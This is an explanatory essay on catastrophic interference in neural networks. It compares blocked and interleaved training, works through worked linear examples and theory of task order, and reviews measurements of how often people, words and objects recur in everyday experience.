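# Interleaved versus blocked experience and catastrophic interference in people and neural networks

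## Blocked and interleaved training, and the argument about everyday experience

Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is a steep loss of performance on earlier material when a neural network trains on later material. Neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and language models, learn from examples. A network that has learned one task and then trains only on a second will often fail at the first within a few rounds of training. A task here is any body of material with its own inputs and correct outputs, such as a classification rule, a language or a text domain. People forget too, but seldom as much or as abruptly, and since the late 1980s this difference has troubled psychologists who use networks as models of memory.

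One possible explanation is that people keep their old skills largely because they keep having occasions to use them. In the standard test, a network trains on one task for a long stretch, then moves to the next and never goes back. Everyday experience is rarely ordered this way. A child who starts on subtraction still meets addition, and an adult who takes up Spanish still speaks English at work.

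### How new learning changes old answers

A network consists of simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. An input activates the first layer, the weights determine how strongly each unit drives the next ones, and the last layer gives the answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe the effects of learning as superimposed on one another, because the network stores everything it learns in the same weights rather than storing each fact separately. In their example of a network that reads words aloud, training on HAVE may change weights that the network also uses for GAVE, which makes its pronunciation of GAVE worse. Shared weights can also help the network apply a spelling rule learned from many words to a word it has never met.

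Training proceeds by gradient steps. The program runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the correct one. It then works out the gradient, which lists for every weight how quickly the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves each weight a small distance the other way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

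Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The loss covers only the current examples, so the formula has no term for earlier ones.

A model with two weights is enough to show the interference. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both weights start at 0. In task A, the correct output for the input (1, 1) is 2. Gradient steps on A raise the weights equally until they reach (1, 1), which gives the correct output. In task B, the correct output for the input (1, 0) is 0. Only the first weight affects this output, so training on B lowers that weight to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model now gets B right, but its output for A has dropped from 2 to 1. The weights (0, 2) would satisfy both tasks, but training on B doesn't lead there because B's loss doesn't depend on the second weight. If training then returns to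 A, the weights move to (0.5, 1.5). Another block of B returns the first weight to 0, and this time A's output falls only to 1.5. Further alternation leaves it at 1.75, then 1.875, getting closer to 2 each time.

Real networks have vastly more weights, but this does not stop them from forgetting. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recall a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the many small changes that serve a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, which turned out to be wrong. Van de Ven and colleagues also point out that a network that forgets the first of two tasks when they come in sequence can learn both when they are mixed, so lack of capacity is not the cause either.

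### The addition experiment

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first demonstrated catastrophic interference in 1989, using simple arithmetic. According to Hetherington and Seidenberg, who rebuilt the experiment the same year, the network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each of the two digits had its own 12 input units, and the other four encoded the operation, such as plus or times. Half of the output units gave the tens column of the answer and half the ones column. Each digit switched on three adjacent units, so 3 and 4 shared two units, and 3 and 5 shared one.

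McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the ones facts (1+1, 1+2, 3+1 and so on) until it made no errors, then trained it on the twos facts alone. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos, and to 30% after two. When they instead drew problems at random from the whole set throughout training, the same network learned all the sums. They also varied the number of hidden units, the learning rate and other settings, but found no remedy that satisfied them. The two-weight example suggests that a lower learning rate alone would not help, because if training on B runs to completion, the weights end up in the same place however small the steps are.

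The replication gave similar results. Over five runs, with 16 problems in each set, the average number of ones facts answered correctly dropped from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. Human memory does not usually behave like this. As McCloskey and Cohen noted, people in list-learning experiments almost never unlearn the earlier material completely.

Hetherington and Seidenberg then retrained the network on the ones facts, together with a new set of threes facts. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. Some of that speed reflects how fast the network learned in general rather than its memory of the ones, because it learned the threes about as quickly over those five passes. Over the first 25 passes, however, it relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes. Psychologists use the term relearning savings for the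 amount by which relearning forgotten material is quicker than learning it the first time. The weights had therefore kept some information about the ones facts that the test scores did not reveal.

Hetherington and Seidenberg used this to make an early version of the argument about everyday experience. They argued that interference may depend critically on blocked training, and that such a rigid scheme bears little resemblance to how children learn. McCloskey and Cohen had chosen their training sequence because children start with easy sums and move on, rather than meeting them all in random order. Children do get new material in sequence, but they also keep meeting the old material, so the dispute is about how much of the old material comes back and how soon.

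### Run length, recurrence interval and time scale

Blocked training stays on one task for a long stretch before moving to the next, and in its strictest form never returns to an earlier task. Interleaved training alternates between tasks, so each one recurs before training ends. The two differ in run length, which is how long training stays on one task before it switches. They also differ in recurrence interval, which is the time, or the number of other tasks, between two encounters with the same task. In the schedules below, each letter stands for one training example.

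| Schedule | Run length | Examples of B before A returns |
|---|---|---|
| AAAABBBB | 4 | A does not return |
| AABBAABB | 2 | 2 |
| ABABABAB | 1 | 1 |

All three contain four As and four Bs, so the learner gets the same practice at each task and only the order differs. Order alone can account for nearly all of the forgetting. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) found that on three image benchmarks, the forgetting of task A almost exactly matched the difference in A's loss between the two training orders. The usual upper bound for comparison is joint training, which shuffles all the tasks together. McCloskey and Cohen used joint training when they drew sums at random from the whole set, though they called it concurrent.

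With only two tasks, run length and recurrence interval rise and fall together. With more tasks, runs can be short even when recurrence intervals are long. The sequence ABCDABCD has the shortest possible runs, but three other tasks occur before A returns, and with a thousand tasks in rotation there would be 999. This difference matters for any comparison with daily life, in which people switch often but among a great many things.

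There is no natural place to draw a line between blocked and interleaved training. In *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving*, Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023) split a set of photographs in ten categories into two five-category tasks and varied how long a network trained on one task before switching to the other. The runs ranged from one small batch, or 1/48 of a full pass through a task's pictures, which comes close to joint training, to 90 passes, with only one switch. One of the schedules that Mayo and colleagues count as interleaved has runs of 15 passes, or roughly 370,000 training examples. Most people would call that schedule blocked, since a person looking at one picture a second would spend more than a hundred hours on the first task before seeing the second.

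Whether a run of similar data counts as long therefore depends on how fast the learner changes. *Active Long Term Memory Networks* (2016) suggests that interference might appear when the data take longer to mix than the system takes to learn. Data have mixed, here, once a stretch of the stream looks like a fair sample of the whole. For example, a school timetable that gives each subject an hour is blocked within the morning and interleaved over the week. A learner that adapts completely within the hour would track one subject at a time, while one that shifts only slightly would in effect average over all of them.

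Real streams of experience also do not always switch cleanly between tasks. van de Ven and colleagues describe a schedule by the probability, at each moment, that the next example comes from each task. In strict blocking, one task has probability 1 and the others have probability 0 until the switch. Joint training holds the probabilities fixed. Between these extremes, the probabilities can change gradually, as when a student's reading shifts from one subject to another over a term.

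A schedule also does not specify whether the learner can tell which task it faces. Information that identifies the task is a context signal. In the experiment by Mayo and colleagues, the network received an explicit context signal, which selected the set of output units to read. People usually have cues, such as the language of a conversation or the instrument in their hands, but sometimes they have to work out the task from their mistakes.

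### Natural recurrence and replay

Old material can come back in two ways. In natural recurrence, the environment brings it back without any action by the learner. In replay, the learner presents past material to itself again, either stored or generated, mixed with new material. Engineers often implement replay by keeping a sample of old examples in a memory buffer. Replay can also use generated material. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had language models generate samples from their own training distribution and replayed these while the models trained on something new. In neuroscience, an influential theory holds that the hippocampus replays recent experience to the cortex.

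An old example produces the same gradient step whether it is replayed or recurs naturally. Replay requires stored examples or a generator, and time to run, but it can help the learner retain a task that no longer occurs in the environment. Natural recurrence requires no storage, but it protects only the tasks that the environment continues to supply. Gandhi, Shah and colleagues (2024) make natural recurrence the core of their proposal in *Catastrophic Interference is Mitigated in Naturalistic Power-Law Learning Environments*, in which a learner would store no examples of earlier tasks and would rehearse only those that recur naturally.

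That dependence may be less of a handicap than it sounds. Psychologists of memory use the term "need probability" for the chance that a piece of knowledge will be needed now, given when and how often it was needed before. If tasks that have come up often and recently are also the most likely to come up next, natural recurrence protects the skills likely to be needed soon, and the skills that fade are mostly ones that won't be. Skills for rare emergencies are the obvious exception, since they can fade before they are needed.

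The two processes are somewhat harder to separate in people, because people choose much of what they experience. Someone who calls a cousin every Sunday to keep up her Polish has arranged to hear and use the language regularly. The examples come from outside her head, so this is not replay, but she helped bring them about.

### The argument in four premises

Mayo and colleagues note that researchers typically present each task to a network as a distinct episode, while people in natural surroundings return to tasks repeatedly, often before they have mastered them. The argument from this contrast to human memory has four premises, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

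1. **Shared weights are overwritten when training is blocked and nothing returns.** The addition experiment is the classic case. How bad the loss gets depends on how far the two tasks pull the same weights in different directions, which is a matter for theory as well as simulation.

2. **If old tasks return often enough, they survive.** McClelland, a psychologist who works with network models, reports that he and his colleagues avoided catastrophic interference in 1995 by presenting new information repeatedly in among known information. "Often enough" has no fixed value, however. It varies with the learning rate, the number of tasks and their similarity, so a threshold for one network need not hold for another, let alone for a brain.

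3. **Everyday experience returns often enough.** This is a claim about the world, and measurement can settle part of it. Gandhi and colleagues rely on earlier findings that the chance of meeting something again declines as a power function of the time since the last encounter. Such a curve describes the gaps. Whether the gaps are short enough depends on the learner's threshold.

4. **This accounts for much of the human resistance to catastrophic interference.** Recurrence could rescue networks and be common in daily life and still do little for people, if their brains would preserve old tasks anyway. The telling cases are those in which material has stopped returning. If people keep it regardless, recurrence cannot be what preserved it. There is also some dispute about how much resistance needs explaining. Mayo and colleagues state flatly that people do forget catastrophically, and that knowledge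 builds up because memories consolidate and repeated experience slows forgetting.

The main rival explanations are replay in the brain, separate representations for separate tasks, and size and prior knowledge. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) built separate task representations into a network that learned two tasks in sequence without forgetting. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* attributes much of the reduced interference in large language models to size and prior knowledge.

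## Why the order of training decides what a network forgets

The first two premises are that new training overwrites shared weights and that old tasks survive if they return often enough. Both concern the learning rule itself, so they can be tested mathematically. In a small enough model, one can calculate exactly how much of task A the model forgets during a period of training on task B, and how much less it forgets during the next period on B, after it has trained on A again.

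### One step on a new task

Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of the two tasks' losses. A gradient step on B moves the weights by $-\eta g_B$, and to a first approximation the loss on A changes by

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B$$

The inner product $g_A\cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on B also lowers the loss on A. If it is zero, as when the tasks depend on different weights, the step leaves the loss on A roughly unchanged. If it is negative, the step on B raises the loss on A.

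When the network has learned task A perfectly, A's gradient is zero, so the formula alone predicts no forgetting. The first step on B does very little harm, but it moves the weights away from A's solution, so A's gradient is no longer zero. After that, A's gradient usually conflicts with B's, because steps on B move the weights away from A's solution and steps on A would move them back.

Kwapong separates the two effects. If $\delta$ is the total movement of the weights since training on A ended, the rise in A's loss is approximately

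$$g_A\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_A\,\delta$$

The first term is the slope of A's loss where training on A stopped. The second measures how steeply A's loss curves upward along the path, where $H_A$ is the Hessian, which describes how fast A's gradient changes as the weights move. In networks that had learned A well, the leftover gradient of A was 2–7% as large as B's, and most of the early damage came from curvature. In a small image network that had reached only 78% accuracy, the leftover gradient was up to 94% as large as B's and slope accounted for as much as 57% of the damage, so the loss on a half-learned task can start rising from the first step of training on B.

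### Why the order of steps matters

If gradient steps simply added up, their order would make no difference. It matters because the first step changes the gradient that the second one uses. After a step on A, B's gradient is approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$ instead of $g_B$. After a step on B, A's gradient is approximately $g_A - \eta H_A g_B$. Subtracting the final weights of one order from those of the other gives

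$$w_{AB} - w_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B)$$

The expression in parentheses is a Lie bracket, which measures how much the result of two motions depends on their order. Benoit Dherin conjectured in 2023 that it might be linked to catastrophic forgetting, and Kwapong tested the idea in a November 2026 paper.

Its most striking result is that the forgetting of A almost exactly matches the gap in A's loss between the two training orders, but this is also its least informative result. Forgetting is A's loss after training on A and then B, minus A's loss right after training on A. The order gap starts from the same loss but subtracts A's loss after training on B and then A. Both subtracted losses come from a network that has just trained on A and does well on it, so the two differences are nearly equal whatever causes the forgetting. Kwapong also calls the result "close to true by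 construction".

The formula describes two small steps, so predicting the outcome of several hundred is a harder test. Kwapong computed the bracket during the first 20 steps on B, about 5% of the training. In networks that had learned A well, the bracket's size had a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.83 with how much A's loss differed between training orders. In the image network, which had only half learned A, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.29.

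Even the good results are stronger evidence about curvature than about order. They support the simpler account, in which training on B harms A to the extent that A's loss rises steeply along B's path. The term $H_A g_B$, which describes how A's loss curves in the direction of B's steps, predicted forgetting about as well as the whole bracket. The formula also describes a gap between weights, but in one set of runs the bracket's correlation with that gap was −0.06. The networks were also small, and the longest test covered five tasks.

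### Two tasks worked in full

Suppose the earlier two-weight model starts again with both weights at zero and has two new tasks to learn. In task A, the input (1, 0) should give 1. In task B, the input (0.5, 0.866) should give 1.366. The weights (1, 1) solve both tasks. The model trains on each task until it fits that task exactly, then switches to the other.

Fitting A moves the weights to (1, 0). The output for B is then 0.5, which is 0.866 too low. Gradient steps on B can only move the weights along the direction of B's input. That input has length 1, so the weights must move 0.866 in that direction to close the gap. This adds 0.433 to the first weight and 0.75 to the second. The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has risen from 1 to 1.433.

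| After fitting | Weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | −0.866 |
| B | (1.433, 0.750) | 0.433 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0.750) | 0 | −0.217 |
| B | (1.108, 0.938) | 0.108 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0.938) | 0 | −0.054 |
| B | (1.027, 0.984) | 0.027 | 0 |

If A never returns, its error stays at 0.433 however long training on B continues. If A does return, its error after each further cycle is a quarter of what it was after the previous one. Refitting A removes its error every time, but the lasting gain is that the next block of B does less damage, because the weights are closer to (1, 1). This improvement does not require short blocks, since every block here lasts until the model has nothing more to learn from it.

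The same example illustrates the bracket. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 1, a single step fits either task exactly. The formula for the order gap is also exact, because the loss is quadratic. When the weights start at zero, the gap is (0.433, −0.433). The first component is A's error after one pass through A and then B. A has no error in the reverse order, because it comes last.

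### Which similarities do most harm

The inputs in this example lie 60 degrees apart. For a general angle $\theta$, let B's input be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and its target $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, so that (1, 1) still solves both tasks. After A has come first, the weights are at distance 1 from (1, 1). Each later fit multiplies that distance by $\cos\theta$, and a fraction $\sin\theta$ of what remains after a fit of B shows up as error on A. After $n$ cycles the error on A is therefore

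$$\sin\theta\,\cos^{2n-1}\theta$$

| Angle between inputs | After 1 cycle | After 3 cycles | After 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.171 | 0.161 | 0.130 |
| 30° | 0.433 | 0.244 | 0.033 |
| 45° | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 60° | 0.433 | 0.027 | below 0.001 |
| 80° | 0.171 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

After one pass, forgetting is worst when the tasks are moderately similar, at 45 degrees apart. Tasks 10 degrees apart and tasks 80 degrees apart cause equally little forgetting at that stage, but repeating them has very different effects. At 80 degrees, each fit removes most of the remaining distance to the common solution. At 10 degrees, a model that has fitted one task already nearly fits the other, so each visit changes little and the small error persists. After $n$ cycles, the worst angle satisfies $\tan^2\theta = 1/(2n-1)$, which gives 24 degrees for three cycles and 13 for ten.

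A few returns therefore suffice for tasks with little in common, while similar tasks need many, though they have less to lose in the first place. (Whether people find similar material harder to keep apart is a question for experiments.)

### From two tasks to many

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, extend this picture to any number of tasks. Each example in a task gives one equation that the weights must satisfy. If there are more weights than independent equations, the weights that solve the task form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface. Gradient descent ends at the point on that surface nearest to where it started, so fitting a task projects the current weights onto the task's solutions. The analysis assumes that some set of weights $w^\star$ solves every task. Under that assumption, fitting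 a task never moves the weights farther from $w^\star$, because a projection onto a flat surface containing $w^\star$ can't increase the distance to it.

Evron and colleagues measure forgetting separately from distance to $w^\star$. They define forgetting after $k$ fits as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. They call forgetting catastrophic for a given ordering if its worst case, over all sets of tasks that share a solution, does not shrink to zero as $k$ grows. This is narrower than the usual meaning. The steep loss after the first block of B would count as catastrophic interference in most experiments, but alternating between A and B forever is not catastrophic in this sense, because the error shrinks to zero.

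When each task comes only once, average forgetting can approach 1, the maximum, as the number of tasks grows, and Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which it does. An example with two weights again shows the main idea. It has 91 tasks, all solved by the weights (1, 1), whose inputs point at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 90 degrees, and the model fits them in that order. Each fit after the first multiplies the weights' distance from (1, 1) by the cosine of one degree, so 98.6% of that distance remains after 90 turns. But the direction from (1, 1) to the weights has turned by 90 degrees. The output for the first task is now 1.986 instead of 1, an error almost as large as before training began. Going straight from the first task to the last would have caused no error on the first, since their inputs are perpendicular. Evron and colleagues put most of the tasks close to the first one so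 that nearly all the old tasks fail, not just the earliest.

Recurrence rules this out. If $T$ tasks come round in a fixed cycle, with $T$ at least 3, Evron and colleagues prove that after more than $T$ cycles the worst-case forgetting is at most

$$T^2 \min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},\ \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $k$ counts every fit, repeats included. The bound holds however slowly the weights approach $w^\star$. Nearly identical tasks can keep them far from it almost indefinitely, but in that case the errors are small as well.

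The factor $T^2$ makes the bound much weaker. With ten tasks, $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ falls below 1, and so starts to rule anything out, only after 10,000 fits, or 1,000 rounds of the cycle. A tighter proof may reduce that number, but Evron and colleagues also show that for some sets of tasks forgetting is at least $T^2/(24ek)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. In the worst case, then, the number of rounds needed to keep forgetting below a given level grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. A learner with a thousand tasks in rotation could need many visits to each task, with long intervals between them.

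Random order does better than a fixed cycle. If every fit uses a task drawn at random from the whole set, expected forgetting is at most $9d/k$, however many tasks there are. A fixed cycle can place similar tasks side by side and so repeat the same slow drift every round, while random draws break up that sequence. In a demonstration with 128 tasks and two weights, Evron and colleagues found less forgetting in random order than in a cycle.

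Similar results hold for tasks with yes-or-no answers. In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) studied linear classifiers with a weak penalty on moving away from the previous weights. They too found a damaging sequence in which no task repeats, and they proved that the classifier converges to a solution common to all the tasks when they recur in a cycle or at random.

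### Shuffling without repetition

When tasks are drawn at random, they repeat and their order is mixed, and either could protect old tasks from being forgotten. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) separated the two factors in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* by shuffling a set of tasks and presenting each exactly once. Even without repetition, expected forgetting went to zero as the number of tasks grew.

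The 91 tasks show how large the effect of order can be. Shuffling them changes only the order, but consecutive tasks then differ by 30 degrees on average instead of one. The distance to the common solution typically shrinks by about a quarter at each fit, and one pass through all the tasks, with the learner meeting each as many times as before, usually leaves an error below a millionth.

Each fit is a projection, so by Pythagoras's theorem it reduces the squared distance to $w^\star$ by exactly the squared length of the move. The squared moves therefore cannot add up to more than the initial squared distance, $\lVert w_0 - w^\star\rVert^2$, and over $k$ fits they average at most $1/k$ of it. This means that in any order, most new tasks soon require only small corrections. In random order, the next task is a fair sample of all the tasks, so a small correction on it implies small errors on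 the old ones too. In a slow drift, the next task resembles only the most recent ones, so a small correction on it is no evidence of small errors on those from long ago.

This argument bounds the average error over the sequence. It took longer to prove that the final weights also do well. The first bound for a single shuffled pass shrank only with the fourth root of the number of tasks, so unless the network had few weights, it would take about 24 million tasks to bring the bound down to 0.1. The bounds have since improved quickly, mostly through work on Stefan Kaczmarz's 1937 method for solving linear equations, which turns out to be the same procedure. For $k$ tasks drawn independently at random, Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, proved a rate of $1/k^{3/4}$ in April, and a second paper of theirs reached $1/k$.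 In October, Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave a simpler proof, with a bound of $10\lVert w_0 - w^\star\rVert^2/k$ on a suitably scaled loss. If the starting distance $\lVert w_0 - w^\star\rVert$ is 1, a hundred tasks bring this bound down to 0.1.

In *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) cite a lower limit proportional to $1/k$ for every continual learning scheme, so no method could improve on that rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Schliserman and Koren's bound also applies when tasks are drawn independently from an endless supply and never repeat. For a single shuffled pass through a finite set of tasks, the known rate is slower, at $1/\sqrt{k}$.

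These results change the second premise. A network retains old tasks if they return often enough, but it can also retain them without their returning, as long as later tasks are representative of earlier ones. Similarly, a translator may never see the same sentence twice and still keep up her vocabulary, because new texts keep using the same words. If human retention depends on the order of experience, counting only exact repetitions could therefore underestimate how much experience protects against forgetting.

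But this would help only if everyday experience were well mixed, and in 2025 Evron and colleagues noted that real tasks often change gradually. They also warned that on many standard benchmarks, which divide a dataset into tasks at random, the order alone may explain some of the apparent resistance to forgetting.

Repeating tasks can also fix orderings that fail when each task is used only once. In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) tried always choosing the task that requires the largest change in the weights. By the Pythagorean argument, a large change brings the learner much closer to the common solution, which is why it helps to place dissimilar tasks next to each other. On artificial regression tasks and a set of image classification tasks, this rule reduced the average loss faster than random order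 did. But when the rule could use each task only once, they found sets of tasks for which the loss never approached zero, however many tasks there were. They proved that the loss falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$ when the rule can choose tasks again.

### Hidden units and contradictory tasks

These guarantees apply to linear models that fit every task completely. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, have begun to extend the theory to deep networks, but adding even one hidden layer can change the effect of interleaving.

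Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a network with two hidden units on two tasks, each of which needed only one unit. The network had separate output weights for each task, so it had enough capacity to solve both. As in the linear model, one blocked pass caused the most forgetting when the tasks were moderately similar. After the first task, one unit had specialised and the other was almost inactive. If the second task was nearly the same, the network reused the specialised unit with little change. If it was unrelated, the network used the spare unit. At intermediate similarity, the network did some of both, and the changes to the specialised unit damaged performance on the first task.

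In the linear model, tasks of intermediate similarity recover quickly once they alternate. Lee and colleagues mixed examples of the first task into training on the second, at intervals ranging from every hundred steps to every step. This worked very well for nearly identical and for unrelated tasks, but performance at intermediate similarity remained poor even with mixing at every step. For these intermediate tasks, resetting the network and interleaving both tasks from scratch gave better results on both than continuing from the weights learned on the first task. This suggests that the initial blocked training caused the poor performance, and that bringing back the first task's examples may repair the effects only slowly.

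The other major assumption is that a common solution exists. Evron and colleagues consider this reasonable for networks with far more weights than they need to fit their training data. But extra weights don't help if two tasks require different answers to the same input and nothing indicates which task applies. For example, the input 1 might require the output 1 in task A and 0 in task B. After blocked training, the output matches whichever task came last. Rapid alternation with a small learning rate keeps the output near 0.5, which is wrong for both tasks, and joint training gives the same result. No order can make the network right on both tasks, because a fixed network gives only one output for each input. Some forgetting is desirable in such cases, as when the old answer has become false.

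A context signal can make the tasks compatible. Suppose a second input is 0 in task A and 1 in task B, so the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) then solve both tasks. The two input vectors are 45 degrees apart, which is the worst angle for a single pass. After training on A and then B, the output for A is 0.5 instead of 1, and each further cycle halves the error. If the second input is 3 instead of 1 in task B, the first pass leaves an error of only 0.1. A context signal can thus create a common solution that the network can reach by repeating the tasks, and a strong signal removes most of the interference on the first pass.

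Kwapong's networks show a similar contrast on a larger scale. When pairs of handwritten-digit tasks shared the same two outputs, training on the second task reduced accuracy on the first by an average of 35 percentage points. When each task had its own two outputs, that accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points.

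## How often everyday experience returns to the same things

A learner can retain tasks that come in random order, even if none repeats exactly, but it can lose the earliest ones if the tasks drift slowly. Which case applies to people depends on the order of their experiences. The third premise is that everyday life brings old material back often enough. Testing this requires measuring how long people go between encounters with the same thing. The best-known measurements come from two psychologists who wanted to explain why memories fade the way they do.

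### Headlines, speech to children and email

In 1991, Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, treated memory as a system that manages a huge store and cannot keep all of it at hand. Such a system does best if the items it is most likely to need are the easiest to reach, so they set out to measure how need probability depends on past use. Ideally they would have followed people about and noted every demand on their memories. Since this was infeasible, they used three written records:

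- 730 days of *New York Times* headlines from 1986 and 1987, in which each word requires the reader to remember what it refers to
- transcripts of adults talking to children, in which each word requires the child to remember its meaning
- the email that Anderson received between March 1985 and December 1989, in which each message requires him to remember something about its sender

They analysed all three in the same way. For each item that appeared in a window of 100 days (or 100 utterances, for speech), they recorded how often and how recently it had appeared, then checked whether it appeared on the next day (or in the next utterance). The share of items with a given history that appeared again is the estimated need probability for that history. "Reagan", for example, appeared 52 times in one window, so it counts towards the estimate for items with 52 appearances.

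Need probability rose in proportion to past frequency. A word that had appeared in headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing the next day. For email the chance was 0.9 times the past proportion, and for speech to children it was 0.76 times. These multipliers are below 1 because some of the material had not appeared in the window. About a tenth of Anderson's email came from people who had not written in the previous 100 days, and about a quarter of the words in a new utterance had not occurred in the previous 100 utterances.

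Need probability also fell with the time since last use, and here the shape of the decline matters most. It followed a power function of the time $t$:

$$\text{odds} = c\,t^{-b}$$

The odds are the probability that the item appears divided by the probability that it does not. The exponent $b$ was 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email. An exponential curve did not fit any of the three.

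### A power law and an exponential compared

For email, the fitted curve is $0.336\,t^{-0.83}$, with $t$ in days. The table compares it with an exponential curve that gives the same chances at one day and ten days.

| Days since last message | Chance of a message today, power law | Chance of a message today, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% | about 1 in 4 billion |

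The exponential multiplies the odds by the same factor every day, here about 0.81. The power law multiplies them by about 0.15 each time the gap grows tenfold. Between day 10 and day 100, the power law therefore multiplies the odds by 0.15 once, while the exponential multiplies them by 0.81 ninety times.

Even a 0.7% daily chance of a message becomes substantial over many days. The chance that a silence lasts is the product of the daily chances of no message. Under the power law, old material keeps returning because about three quarters of the silences that have reached ten days end within the next 90. Under the exponential, only about a fifth of them ever end.

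The same calculation implies that 91% of all silences in the email record end within 100 days. That figure overstates the support for the third premise because it counts silences rather than people, and the most frequent correspondents contribute most of the silences. The record also doesn't support claims about gaps longer than its 100-day window. The curve must eventually fall more steeply, because people change jobs and die. If it continued unchanged, every correspondent would eventually write again, since the daily chances add up without limit whenever the exponent is 1 or less.

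Anderson and Schooler were interested in how this pattern matched memory. When Hermann Ebbinghaus relearned lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s, after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days, the time he saved by having learned them before also declined as a power function of the delay. Anderson and Schooler argued that memory has this form because the environment has it. Only the form matches. Ebbinghaus's exponent was 0.126, far smaller than those of the environment, though their theory did not require the exponents to agree. The match also does not show that old memories survive because old material returns.

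### People and places

For *We'll Meet Again*, Pachur, Schooler and Stevens (2014) asked 40 young adults from Berlin universities to record, for 100 days, everyone they talked with for at least five minutes or exchanged at least 100 written words with. On average, each participant listed 77 people and had contact with about eight a day. The odds of contact with a given person fell as a power function of the time since the last contact, with an exponent of 0.91. They also spiked at 7, 14, 21 and 28 days, probably because of weekly routines.

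A fifth of the people accounted for 63% of the contacts. The median person had a 5.5% chance of contact on any day, or about one contact every 18 days. At eight contacts a day, that leaves roughly 150 contacts with other people in between. As a training schedule, this would have short runs and long recurrence intervals, except for the few people a participant sees almost daily. The diaries also understate the long intervals, because they were likely to miss anyone seen less than once in 100 days.

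Epidemiologists also study this repetition, because meeting one person five times spreads a disease less widely than meeting five people. In *Repetition in social contacts*, Loedy et al. (2024) found that estimates that ignore repeated contacts overstate how many different people someone meets in a week.

The pattern also appears in how often chimpanzees meet one another. Stevens, Marewski and colleagues (2016), in *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, analysed 19 years of observations of a community of 143 chimpanzees in Uganda, with 4.9 million usable records of whether a given pair was together on a given day. A power function described the decline in the chance of meeting better than an exponential did, whereas random movement around the territory should have produced an exponential. Stevens and colleagues suggest that this may be because chimpanzees live in parties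 that split and merge over hours or days. Two animals in the same party keep meeting, while two in different parties may be far apart for some time. Baboons should not show the pattern, because they stay together in one troop.

The chimpanzee analysis covers gaps of up to 15 days, and the main diary analysis covers gaps of up to 30. Power laws and exponentials differ most at long gaps, so these records are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for returns after months or years.

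There is less evidence on how often people return to the same places. *Understanding collective regularity in human mobility as a familiar stranger phenomenon* used a month of movement data from across a country to measure the time between encounters of "familiar strangers", people who repeatedly cross paths without direct contact. It attributes these encounters to regular routines rather than chance alone. People who repeatedly meet the same strangers must be returning to the same places at similar times, but this is only indirect evidence of how often a person returns to a given place.

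### What infants see

Infants are a useful case because they have little earlier learning to rely on. Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, analysed head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants, about nine months old on average. They tracked 40 kinds of object whose names children learn early. On average, each kind of object was visible in 45% of the meals, but its name was spoken in only 7%. The ten most visible kinds appeared in 83% of meals, but adults said the name in only 8%.

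The time between repetitions therefore depends on what is being learned. A learner gets practice recognising cups at nearly every meal, but has to wait many meals for a chance to connect the word "cup" with the object, and may then hear the word several times in a few minutes. At meals where an object was present and named, adults said its name an average of 3.4 times.

Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, counted individual objects, such as one particular cup, in the same 87 meals. The most frequent object of each kind made up 61% of an infant's views of that kind within a meal and 48% across all the infant's meals. So the same cup returns at other meals, but it never looks exactly the same twice, because the infant sees it upright, upside down, half hidden or in the dishwasher. In everyday life, the same kinds of situation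 recur, nearly always with different details.

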